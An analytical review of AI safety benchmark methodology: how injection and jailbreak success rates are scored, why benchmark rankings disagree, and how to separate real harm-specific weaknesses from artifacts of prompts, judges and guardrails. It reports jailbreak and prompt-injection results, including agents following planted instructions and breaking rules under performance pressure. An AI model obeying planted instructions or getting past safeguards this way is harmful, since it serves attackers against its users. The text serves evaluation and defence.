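Invalid replies are a bigger problem. InjecAgent scores only replies in a valid format, and the share of valid replies ranged from 39% to 100% across models. Llama 3.1 8B produced 116 valid replies out of 300 and resisted the attack in 32% of them. Its score would be 12% if all its invalid replies counted as successful attacks and 74% if they all counted as safe. Weaker models had more invalid replies, so excluding them affects those models' scores much more.

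### A trade-off that vanished

In early results from the first seven models, safety on AgentHarm appeared to trade off against specificity on R-Judge, with a correlation of -0.64. An easy explanation would have been that models that refuse harmful tasks are generally quicker to classify things as dangerous, including harmless records. That would match the trade-off between refusal and over-refusal in some chat tests.

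The correlation was 0.02 across 18 models. It was -0.64 across seven, but with so few models the usual 95% interval runs from about -0.94 to 0.22. When Wang and colleagues drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 or at most -0.5. A study of only seven models therefore has a good chance of finding a strong correlation even when the full group shows almost none.

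The later figure is also uncertain. Leaving out one developer's models at a time gave values from -0.22 to 0.39, so a modest relation in either direction is still possible. The correlation between R-Judge specificity and MMLU also weakened, from 0.85 across the first nine models to 0.16 across 20.

### How always answering "unsafe" beats five models

R-Judge's official score is F1, which combines precision (the share of records labelled unsafe that really are) and recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches):

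$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose a program labels every record unsafe without reading it. It catches all the unsafe records, so its recall is 1. Its precision is simply π, the share of records in the test that are unsafe. Its score is therefore

$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi}{1+\pi}$$

Of the 571 records that Wang and colleagues used, 301 are unsafe, so π is 0.527 and the program scores 0.690. Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower, between 0.30 and 0.57, although all five could partly distinguish safe records from unsafe ones. If 80% of the records were unsafe, the program would score 0.89.

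The score also doesn't show how good some models are. o3-mini almost never raised a false alarm but missed about 45% of the unsafe records, so its F1 was 0.702, barely above the program's.

Balanced accuracy avoids this problem. It averages the share of unsafe records caught and the share of harmless records cleared, which gives the program 0.5. Specificity, the second share alone, has the opposite flaw, since a program that labelled every record *safe* would score 1. The choice of metric also affects whether R-Judge looks like a test of general ability. For the same replies, MMLU scores correlated at 0.71 with balanced accuracy but at only 0.16 with specificity.

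### Four benchmarks and a column that may be reversed

Li and colleagues ran 12 newer models on AgentHarm, AgentDojo and InjecAgent, and added published results from ODCV-Bench, which tests whether an agent breaks rules to meet a performance target. The table shows the paper's figures for six of the models, where higher means *less* safe.

| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
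|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 100% | 0% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 100% | 0% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 100% | 0% | 45% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10% | 50% | 0% | 39% |
| Grok 4.20 | 74% | 40% | 2% | 67% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | No result | 92% | 42% | 16% |

Grok 4.20 is the least safe model on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench but the safest on AgentDojo. To measure overall agreement, Li and colleagues used Kendall's W, which is 1 if all the rankings are identical. For m rankings with an average rank correlation of r̄ between them,

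$$W = \frac{1+(m-1)\,\bar{r}}{m}$$

Li and colleagues conclude that the four benchmarks' rankings agree no better than random orderings would. They report a Kendall's W of 0.10, which corresponds to an average correlation of -0.2 between rankings. Four unrelated rankings would have a W of 0.25 on average.

However, the AgentDojo column is hard to believe. Three leading models followed the planted instruction every time on AgentDojo and never on InjecAgent, which tests the same weakness. Inspect Evals reports an attack success rate of only 8.5% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a much older model than Claude Opus 4.6.

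One possible reason is that Li and colleagues calculated the column as one minus AgentDojo's "security" score. Inspect Evals describes that score both as whether the agent avoided the attacker's goal and as the attack's success rate, which are opposites. If the score counted successful attacks, subtracting it from one would reverse the column's meaning.

Nobody has confirmed this. Li and colleagues defend the 100% figures as real. They argue that very capable agents follow all instructions, including planted ones, and that rankings were similar across most of AgentDojo's settings. But the rankings would be just as similar if every setting were reversed.

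The conclusion depends heavily on the answer. Based on the paper's rounded figures for the 11 models with complete results, W is about 0.19 with the usual correction for ties. Reversing the AgentDojo column raises it to about 0.56, which corresponds to an average correlation of roughly 0.4. Grok 4.20 would then be the least safe of the 11 on all four benchmarks, and the study's most striking contradiction would disappear.

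Other features of the data limit what W can show. Ten of the 11 models scored exactly 0% on InjecAgent, so that benchmark only separates one model from the rest. Ten of the 11 scored between 4% and 20% on AgentHarm, which had 50 tasks, so each task is worth 2 percentage points. GPT-5.4 also served as AgentHarm's judge, including for its own runs.

### Whether the tests ever shared a construct

Even with a correct column, a low W would be weak evidence against these benchmarks because they test different behaviors. AgentHarm tests whether an agent obeys a harmful user, AgentDojo and InjecAgent test whether it obeys a third party, and ODCV-Bench tests what it does under pressure when nobody has asked for harm. Li and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks measure independent kinds of safety.

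AgentDojo and InjecAgent are the only pair that should agree, but neither study could properly test whether they do. Wang and colleagues had AgentDojo results for only five models, and nearly all the models in Li and colleagues' data tied on InjecAgent.

Resistance to prompt injection may not be a single trait either. *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares attacks that abandon the user's task with attacks that change only part of the answer. If a user wants an announcement for a workshop, planted text might tell the model to print "HACKED" instead, or to write the announcement with the wrong starting time. On language tasks, 3.2% of the baseline attacks, which had fixed targets, succeeded within three tries against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model its developers trained specifically to resist injection. The rate was 36.7% for attacks that asked for a subtle error and 18.4%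 for those that asked for a related harmful result. The ranking of the seven models also changed with the kind of target, so two injection tests could rank models differently just because their attacks have different targets.

Harder attacks can separate models that tie on InjecAgent. On a set of legal tasks in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), planted instructions worked on GPT-5.4 in 58% to 59% of cases and on Claude Opus 4.6 in 10% to 13%, depending on the software that ran the agent. GPT-OSS-120B looked safer than GPT-5.4, at 31%, but this was partly because it could take in less text and missed some of the planted instructions.

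## Which disagreements reveal a real weakness in a model

A model may look safe on a biology benchmark and unsafe on a cyber benchmark because its developer neglected cyber requests in safety training, a weakness that an attacker could exploit. But the two benchmarks probably also differ in their prompts, attacks and judges, and any of these differences could produce the same pair of scores.

### Real gaps and their look-alikes

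A model has a capability-specific safety gap if it is less resistant to requests that involve one harmful capability, or that require one particular skill, and this remains true when the method of testing changes. One example is a model that helps with cyber-attacks more readily than with biological weapons, whether people ask plainly, use a jailbreak or give it tools. The definition includes skills because a weakness may not follow a benchmark's categories. For example, a model might readily write harmful code in every category while refusing to explain anything harmful.

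Three other problems can look like a gap in one harm category. The model may be weak to a single attack across all harms. If role-play works on it for any topic, and only the cyber benchmark uses role-play, the model will look weak on cyber. The prompts or the judge may also be at fault, for example if the judge scores refusals inside code comments as help. Or the low score may be noise, since a study of 20 models and ten harm categories produces 200 scores, and some will be unusually low by chance.

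### Splitting a score into parts

To separate these explanations, researchers can test every model on every harm with every method, and run each test more than once. This is called a crossed design. The score of model m on harm h under method k in run r is then a sum of parts:

$$X_{mhkr} = \mu + M_m + H_h + K_k + (MH)_{mh} + (MK)_{mk} + (HK)_{hk} + (MHK)_{mhk} + e_{mhkr}$$

Here μ is the average of all the scores, and each of the other parts is a departure from what the simpler parts predict.

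| Part | What a low value means |
|---|---|
| Model, M | The model is less safe in general |
| Harm, H | All models do worse on this harm |
| Method, K | All models do worse under this method |
| Model by harm, MH | This model is unusually weak on this harm under all methods |
| Model by method, MK | This model is unusually weak to this method on all harms |
| Harm by method, HK | This method works unusually well on this harm for all models |
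| Three-way, MHK | This model is weak on this harm only under this method |
| Error, e | The score was low in this run only |

If one model has a gap in a specific capability that other models don't share, that gap belongs to the model-by-harm interaction. Without repeated runs, the three-way interaction can't be distinguished from error, because either would appear as an odd score in a single cell.

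Consider two invented models, P and Q, with the following resistance scores.

| | Biology, method 1 | Cyber, method 1 | Biology, method 2 | Cyber, method 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| Model Q | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

P and Q have identical scores under method 1, with a gap of 0.40 between biology and cyber. Under method 2, the gap is still 0.40 for P but -0.02 for Q. P's mean score is 0.675. The harm moves its scores up or down by 0.20, the method moves them by 0.025, and the interaction between harm and method adds nothing. Q's mean is 0.785, and the corresponding figures are 0.095, 0.085 and 0.105. Q's average gap of 0.19 therefore describes its results poorly under either method.

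P's scores alone don't show that P is unusual. If twenty other models average 0.88 on biology and 0.83 on cyber, P's gap is 0.35 larger than the usual 0.05. If they average 0.88 and 0.48, P's gap is ordinary. In that case the cyber prompts may just be harder to resist, or all the models may share a weakness, and we can't tell which from the scores.

The variances of these parts show how to spend a testing budget. Suppose that researchers test each model on both harms with the same n_k methods and run each test n_r times. The share of the differences between models' measured gaps that reflects lasting differences is then

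$$\frac{\sigma^2_{MH}}{\sigma^2_{MH} + \sigma^2_{MHK}/n_k + \sigma^2_{e}/(n_k n_r)}$$

A weakness to one attack across all harms lowers both scores equally, so the model-by-method part cancels. If the three variances are in the ratio 1 to 2 to 1, one run of one method gives a reliability of 0.25. Four runs of that method raise it only to 0.31, while running four different methods once each raises it to 0.57. Repeating a method reduces the random error between runs, but not the error from using an unrepresentative method.

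Estimates of this kind can be very uncertain when there are few models. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six leading models on four safety benchmarks, covering bias, truthfulness, over-refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The reliability of a combined safety score was 0.251, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.879, so the score could be anywhere from worthless to very reliable. The study also contains a clear case of the pattern in model Q. When software around the model split each sycophancy question into pieces for separate calls, Claude Opus 4.6's score fell by 16.8 percentage points, while Llama 4's rose by 18.8 on the same questions.

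### Six checks on an apparent gap

A full crossed design costs a lot, so it makes sense to rule out the cheapest explanations first.

| Check | Result that counts against a gap | Result that supports one |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the run | The gap shrinks to almost nothing, so it was probably noise | The gap is stable for these prompts and this method |
| Rescore the saved replies with another judge | The gap depends on the judge, and people need to label some replies | The gap is probably in the replies themselves |
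| Match the tries and settings | Unequal effort explains it | The harms differ under equal effort |
| Change the prompts and the attack | The weakness is limited to some prompts or one attack | The weakness covers the harm more broadly |
| Run harmless tasks that need the same skill | Ability or over-refusal explains it | The model is less inclined to refuse harmful requests in this area |
| Compare with other models | The other models have the same gap | This model is unusually weak on this harm |

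With 50 prompts per harm and one try each, the standard error of a gap between 0.90 and 0.50 is about 8 points, so a 40-point gap is very unlikely to be chance. With ten prompts per harm, the standard error is 18 points, and a study with many categories could easily find a few large gaps by chance. Results can also drift between runs for reasons the standard error doesn't capture. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, a study of the filters that companies put around models, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) saw results move by up to 10 points between rounds of data collection, so a 5-point gap in a single run is weak evidence of a real difference.

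In the same study, every reported comparison kept its direction and significance under three other judges, although the absolute rates changed. In Gringras, by contrast, replacing the language-model judge with a keyword rule for refusals would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings. Judges can also share errors, so human annotators should label a sample of replies for each type of harm.

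Giving an attack more tries on cyber requests than on biology requests can by itself produce a large gap in success rates. The attack's settings matter too. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) argues that most jailbreaks have many adjustable settings, that success varies substantially across them, and that papers should report the whole range. Without that range, a tester could be comparing a well-tuned attack on cyber requests with a badly tuned one on biology requests.

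Testers can distinguish a real weakness in the model from an artifact of the benchmark by changing the prompts and the attack. This works best if another team writes the new prompts, since the same team might repeat its own habits, and if the new attack differs from the old one in several ways. If the disagreement disappears, testers can restore the old features one at a time to find out which of them caused it.

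When a judge scores how useful a reply is, harmless tasks help separate refusal from inability. Suppose a model gives useful harmful help on 50% of cyber requests and 10% of biology requests. On harmless tasks of similar difficulty, it succeeds at 90% of the cyber ones and 15% of the biology ones. As a rough estimate, it helps with 56% of the harmful cyber tasks it can do (0.50/0.90) and 67% of the harmful biology tasks it can do (0.10/0.15). The model is more useful to a cyber attacker than to a biology attacker today, but the scores are not evidence that its cyber refusals are weaker.

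The same tasks can reveal over-refusal. If the model refuses most ordinary biology questions, its high biology score may come from avoiding the subject.

The comparison with other models comes last because it needs the most data. It is the only check that can support a claim about one model in particular, but a developer who only wants to know where its own model needs work can stop after the fifth check.

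### A crossed design with 16 models

*MMJailBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes close to the full design for models that accept both text and images. It combines each of 272 harmful goals, spread across nine domains, with six framings (such as a story or an academic analysis), five kinds of image, and two ways of delivering the instruction (as text or inside an image). That makes 16,320 prompts per model and 261,120 replies from 16 models.

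The paper reports each model's average success rate by harm domain and by framing, but it doesn't report variance components. The following estimates, calculated from its two tables of averages, show how much each component contributes to the differences between scores.

| Part | Models and harm domains | Models and framings |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 75% | 50% |
| Harm domain or framing | 17% | 27% |
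| Combination with the model | 8% | 22% |

The model matters most in both tables. A model's extra weakness or strength is typically about 7 percentage points on one harm and about 14 points on one framing. So if two teams each tested one harm with different framings, the framings could easily produce an apparent gap. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an older open model, the attack success rate was 91% with the academic framing and under 1% with one that assigned the model a system role. LLaVA-OneVision 1.5 had the opposite pattern, with 36% for the academic framing and 51% for the system role.

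Some models with similar average attack success rates differ by type of harm. Qwen3-VL-Plus and Qwen2.5-VL-7B both averaged about 60%, but attacks on cyber requests succeeded 81% of the time on Qwen3-VL-Plus and 67% of the time on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. On violence, the rates were 43% and 67%. These differences are good candidates for capability-specific gaps, because each figure averages over the same framings, images and ways of delivering the instruction. But the tables don't break the harm results down by framing, so the averages could still hide a pattern like Q's.

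The paper calls framing the dominant source of variation, and the split above supports this as far as harm domains are concerned. The paper's summary for each model is harder to interpret because it uses the range between the highest and lowest success rates. By that measure, success rates vary more across individual goals than across framings in 14 of the 16 models. But a range over 272 goals will nearly always be wider than a range over six framings, so variances are the better comparison.

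The gap between the two ways of delivering the instruction varies much more by model than by type of harm. Putting the instruction inside an image lowered the average success rate from 51% to 41%, with drops of 6 to 12 points in all 18 subcategories of harm. Across models, the gap ranged from under 1 point to 50. Misreading explains little of the average drop, since the rates were still 51% and 42% after Wang and colleagues removed replies that showed the model had misunderstood.

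These percentages can't fall below zero, which distorts the split somewhat. GPT-5's average success rate was only 2%, so it can't be 30 points stronger on sexual content than on cyber, as the average model in the study was. The analysis treats GPT-5's smaller gap as specific to that model, but it may only result from its low success rate. GPT-5 was also the judge, including for its own replies. Its verdicts agreed closely with human experts' overall, with success rates within 0.3 points, but a separate check for each model and harm would be more reassuring.

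### Differences by harm and by language

Some hazards draw more unsafe replies than others on plain requests, but these gaps can shrink when testers add attacks. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models on 24 requests for each of 11 hazards, first plainly and then with 11 attacks. The table shows the share of unsafe replies for four of the hazards, averaged over the models.

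| Hazard | Plain requests | With attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.6% | 16.7% |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.7% | 17.9% |
| Hate | 17.7% | 21.8% |
| Sexual content | 20.3% | 17.7% |

The range across all 11 hazards fell from about 19 points to 8 under attack. Maple and colleagues suggest that attacks disguise requests that models would otherwise recognise, so refusal rates can fall furthest for the hazards that models refuse most reliably. If so, the gap between weapons and hate on plain requests is a poor guide to the gap under attack.

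Errors by the judge may explain some of this convergence. On human-labelled replies, it flagged 37.9% of the safe ones as unsafe. At that rate, a perfectly safe model would appear unsafe 37.9% of the time, yet the measured average was 11.1% for plain requests and 18.7% with attacks. The judge must therefore have wrongly flagged a smaller share of safe replies on the benchmark, perhaps because many were simple refusals. But if false alarms made up much of the rate under attack, they would make the rates for different hazards more similar. The 1.6% plain rate for violent crimes is also based on only three flagged replies out of 192.

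Differences between languages raise a similar problem with judges. Ford, Van Doren and colleagues (*Same Model, Different Weakness*, 2026) gave four models 363 harmful scenarios in US English and in a careful human translation into Mexican Spanish. Nine native speakers of each language rated the replies in that language on a five-level harm scale, and any rating above the lowest level counted as a successful attack.

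| Model | English | Mexican Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Pixtral Large | 50.5% | 32.0% |
| Qwen Omni | 31.2% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5 | 18.1% | 11.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.3% | 11.4% |

Pixtral Large was the least safe model in English, and Qwen Omni was the least safe in Spanish. Ford and colleagues argue that more lenient raters in one language would have shifted all four models' ratings the same way. Their argument rules out a uniform difference between the panels, but the Spanish-speaking raters may have judged one model's style of reply differently. Having bilingual raters score replies in both languages would be a better test.

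If the reversal is real and language counts as part of the method, it is a model-by-method effect. If the weakness appeared in the same language across different attacks and judges, it would instead be a gap tied to one skill. The results differed by attack, however, with role-play working less well in Spanish and harmful images working better. The choice of scenario also mattered more than the choice of model, so a benchmark with different scenarios might not show the same reversal.

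### Safeguards that cover one domain

The clearest evidence that a model's resistance to misuse varies by type of harm comes from tests of deployed systems, where developers have deliberately protected some areas more than others. The UK government's AI Security Institute measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on many harmful requests. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about this work, Davies reports that breaking one model took about five hours for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harms. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) also describes a model that was much harder to jailbreak for biological misuse than for other requests.

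These results come from one team, and Davies calls time a rough measure. The order of the work might also matter, since experts who have already broken a model know more about it. But a thirtyfold difference is large and has a known cause. According to the AI Security Institute, some safeguards, such as extra monitoring models, are designed for a single category of misuse. Biology may also be easier to defend because fewer harmless requests resemble the harmful ones. This evidence of a cause is valuable because it doesn't depend on the benchmark's prompts or judge.

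Protection varies even within biology. The institute found requests within protected categories that models answered without any jailbreak. A high average score for resisting biological misuse can therefore hide a narrower gap, which a benchmark with only a few biology prompts would probably miss.

In June 2026, Anthropic released one model in two forms, which allows an unusually clean comparison. Claude Fable 5, for general use, has additional safeguards that block tasks in high-risk areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 lacks the relevant safeguards and is available only to a few trusted partners. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) describes the same arrangement for the next version.

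Because Fable and Mythos share the same underlying model, differences between their scores should come from the safeguards. Suppose Fable resisted 95% of biology requests and Mythos resisted 60%, while both resisted 80% of harassment requests. Fable's added safeguards would then account for the whole 35-point difference in biology and for none of the harassment score. Few outsiders can run this comparison, because most lack access to Mythos.

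These safeguards also make it harder to tell which model a benchmark has tested. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that when a classifier detects a restricted biology task, the system sends the request to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. A benchmark that scores how useful "Fable 5" is on these requests may actually be scoring Opus 5. The safeguards redirect some harmless requests too, so a benchmark needs to include harmless biology tasks alongside the harmful ones.

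### How much of the refusing a guardrail does

A guardrail is a filter that checks requests before they reach the model. A safety score for the whole system usually adds the guardrail's refusals to the model's own. Zhang and colleagues separated the two in their guardrail study. The guardrail returned a fixed sentence for each blocked request, so they could count the blocked requests exactly and then count the model's own refusals among the remaining replies.

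The tests used one text-only guardrail in front of two open models, with 100 harmful prompts per test. Most of the change came from differences in what the guardrail could read.

| What the guardrail read | Blocked by the guardrail | Refused by the model | Guardrail's share of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| A harmless placeholder, with the request in an image | 0 | All the refusals | 0% |
| The disguised request that the attacker sent | 28 to 30 | 34 to 44 | 41% to 45% |
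| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

A real guardrail could face either of the first two situations. The third can't occur in deployment, because the testers gave the guardrail the plain text that the attacker had hidden. Zhang and colleagues found that released testing code can make this mistake easy, since it often doesn't distinguish what the attacker sent from the text stored in the benchmark.

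Total refusals can hide a guardrail's weakness. When the requests were in images, one model with a text-only guardrail refused 91 of 100, and the same model with a guardrail that also reads images refused all 100. The text-only guardrail had blocked none of the requests, so the model itself made all 91 refusals, whereas the guardrail that reads images had blocked 99. With a more permissive model, attacks succeeded 60% of the time without a guardrail, about 60% with either of two text-only guardrails, and 2% with the one that reads images.

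The guardrail's share of refusals can also overstate the harm it prevents, because the model might have refused the same requests anyway. When the guardrail read what the attacker sent, it produced over 40% of the refusals but lowered the attack success rate by only 9 to 20 points.

The experiments did not compare harm categories, but they have a fairly direct implication for gaps between them. Suppose a company adds a text-only guardrail for biology to a model with no special protection in any area. Text benchmarks would show strong resistance in biology and weak resistance in cyber, under many framings and judges. That difference would disappear if the requests were put in images. To tell whether a gap comes from the model or its filters, testers have to count model refusals and filter blocks separately and try at least one channel the filter doesn't cover.

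### What one confirmed failure proves

If someone gets a model to produce working attack code, the model has a vulnerability, whatever the correlations between benchmarks. This gives a developer good reason to act on a single serious failure without waiting for a study of 16 models.

For example, the AI Security Institute needed six hours to develop a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. This proves that the tested safeguards could fail on cyber misuse. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the institute from verifying the final version, so the result does not prove that the same attack still works.

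Such a failure is also not evidence that GPT-5.5 is less safe than other models, because the institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested. Nor is it enough to show a weakness specific to cyber, since the same jailbreak might work on other harms. Nguyen and colleagues similarly note that a successful attack shows that a weakness exists, but not how consistently the attack works or how much effort it takes.

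The more often testers try to break a model, the more likely they are to find a failure. Suppose two models each have a 0.5% chance of giving harmful help on any try. A team that makes 1,000 tries on the first model and ten on the second has about a 99% chance of finding a failure in the first and only a 5% chance in the second. The first would look worse although the two are equally safe. Popular models may well have worse reputations because people test them more.

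Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish describing a test's results from drawing a general conclusion from them. A saved reply and a competent judge are enough to establish that an attack worked on a model on one occasion. The claim that the model is weaker on cyber than its competitors also covers requests and attacks that nobody has tried yet, and supporting it requires comparable evidence from the other models and the other harms.

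A single failure can be more informative when its severity and the effort behind it are also measured. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Under identical conditions, the cost varied more than a hundredfold. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack in the test, with no universal jailbreak found below an estimated cost of $14,000. These estimates support a claim about which models are better defended overall, which the existence of a jailbreak alone can't do.

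Anthropic has proposed a severity scale for individual cyber jailbreaks, from CJS-0 to CJS-4. According to IT Brief New Zealand, the rating depends partly on how much capability the attacker gains and how broad that gain is. A trick that gets one rude sentence and a method that unlocks a whole range of cyber-attacks both show that a model can be jailbroken, but only the second would justify taking the model offline.
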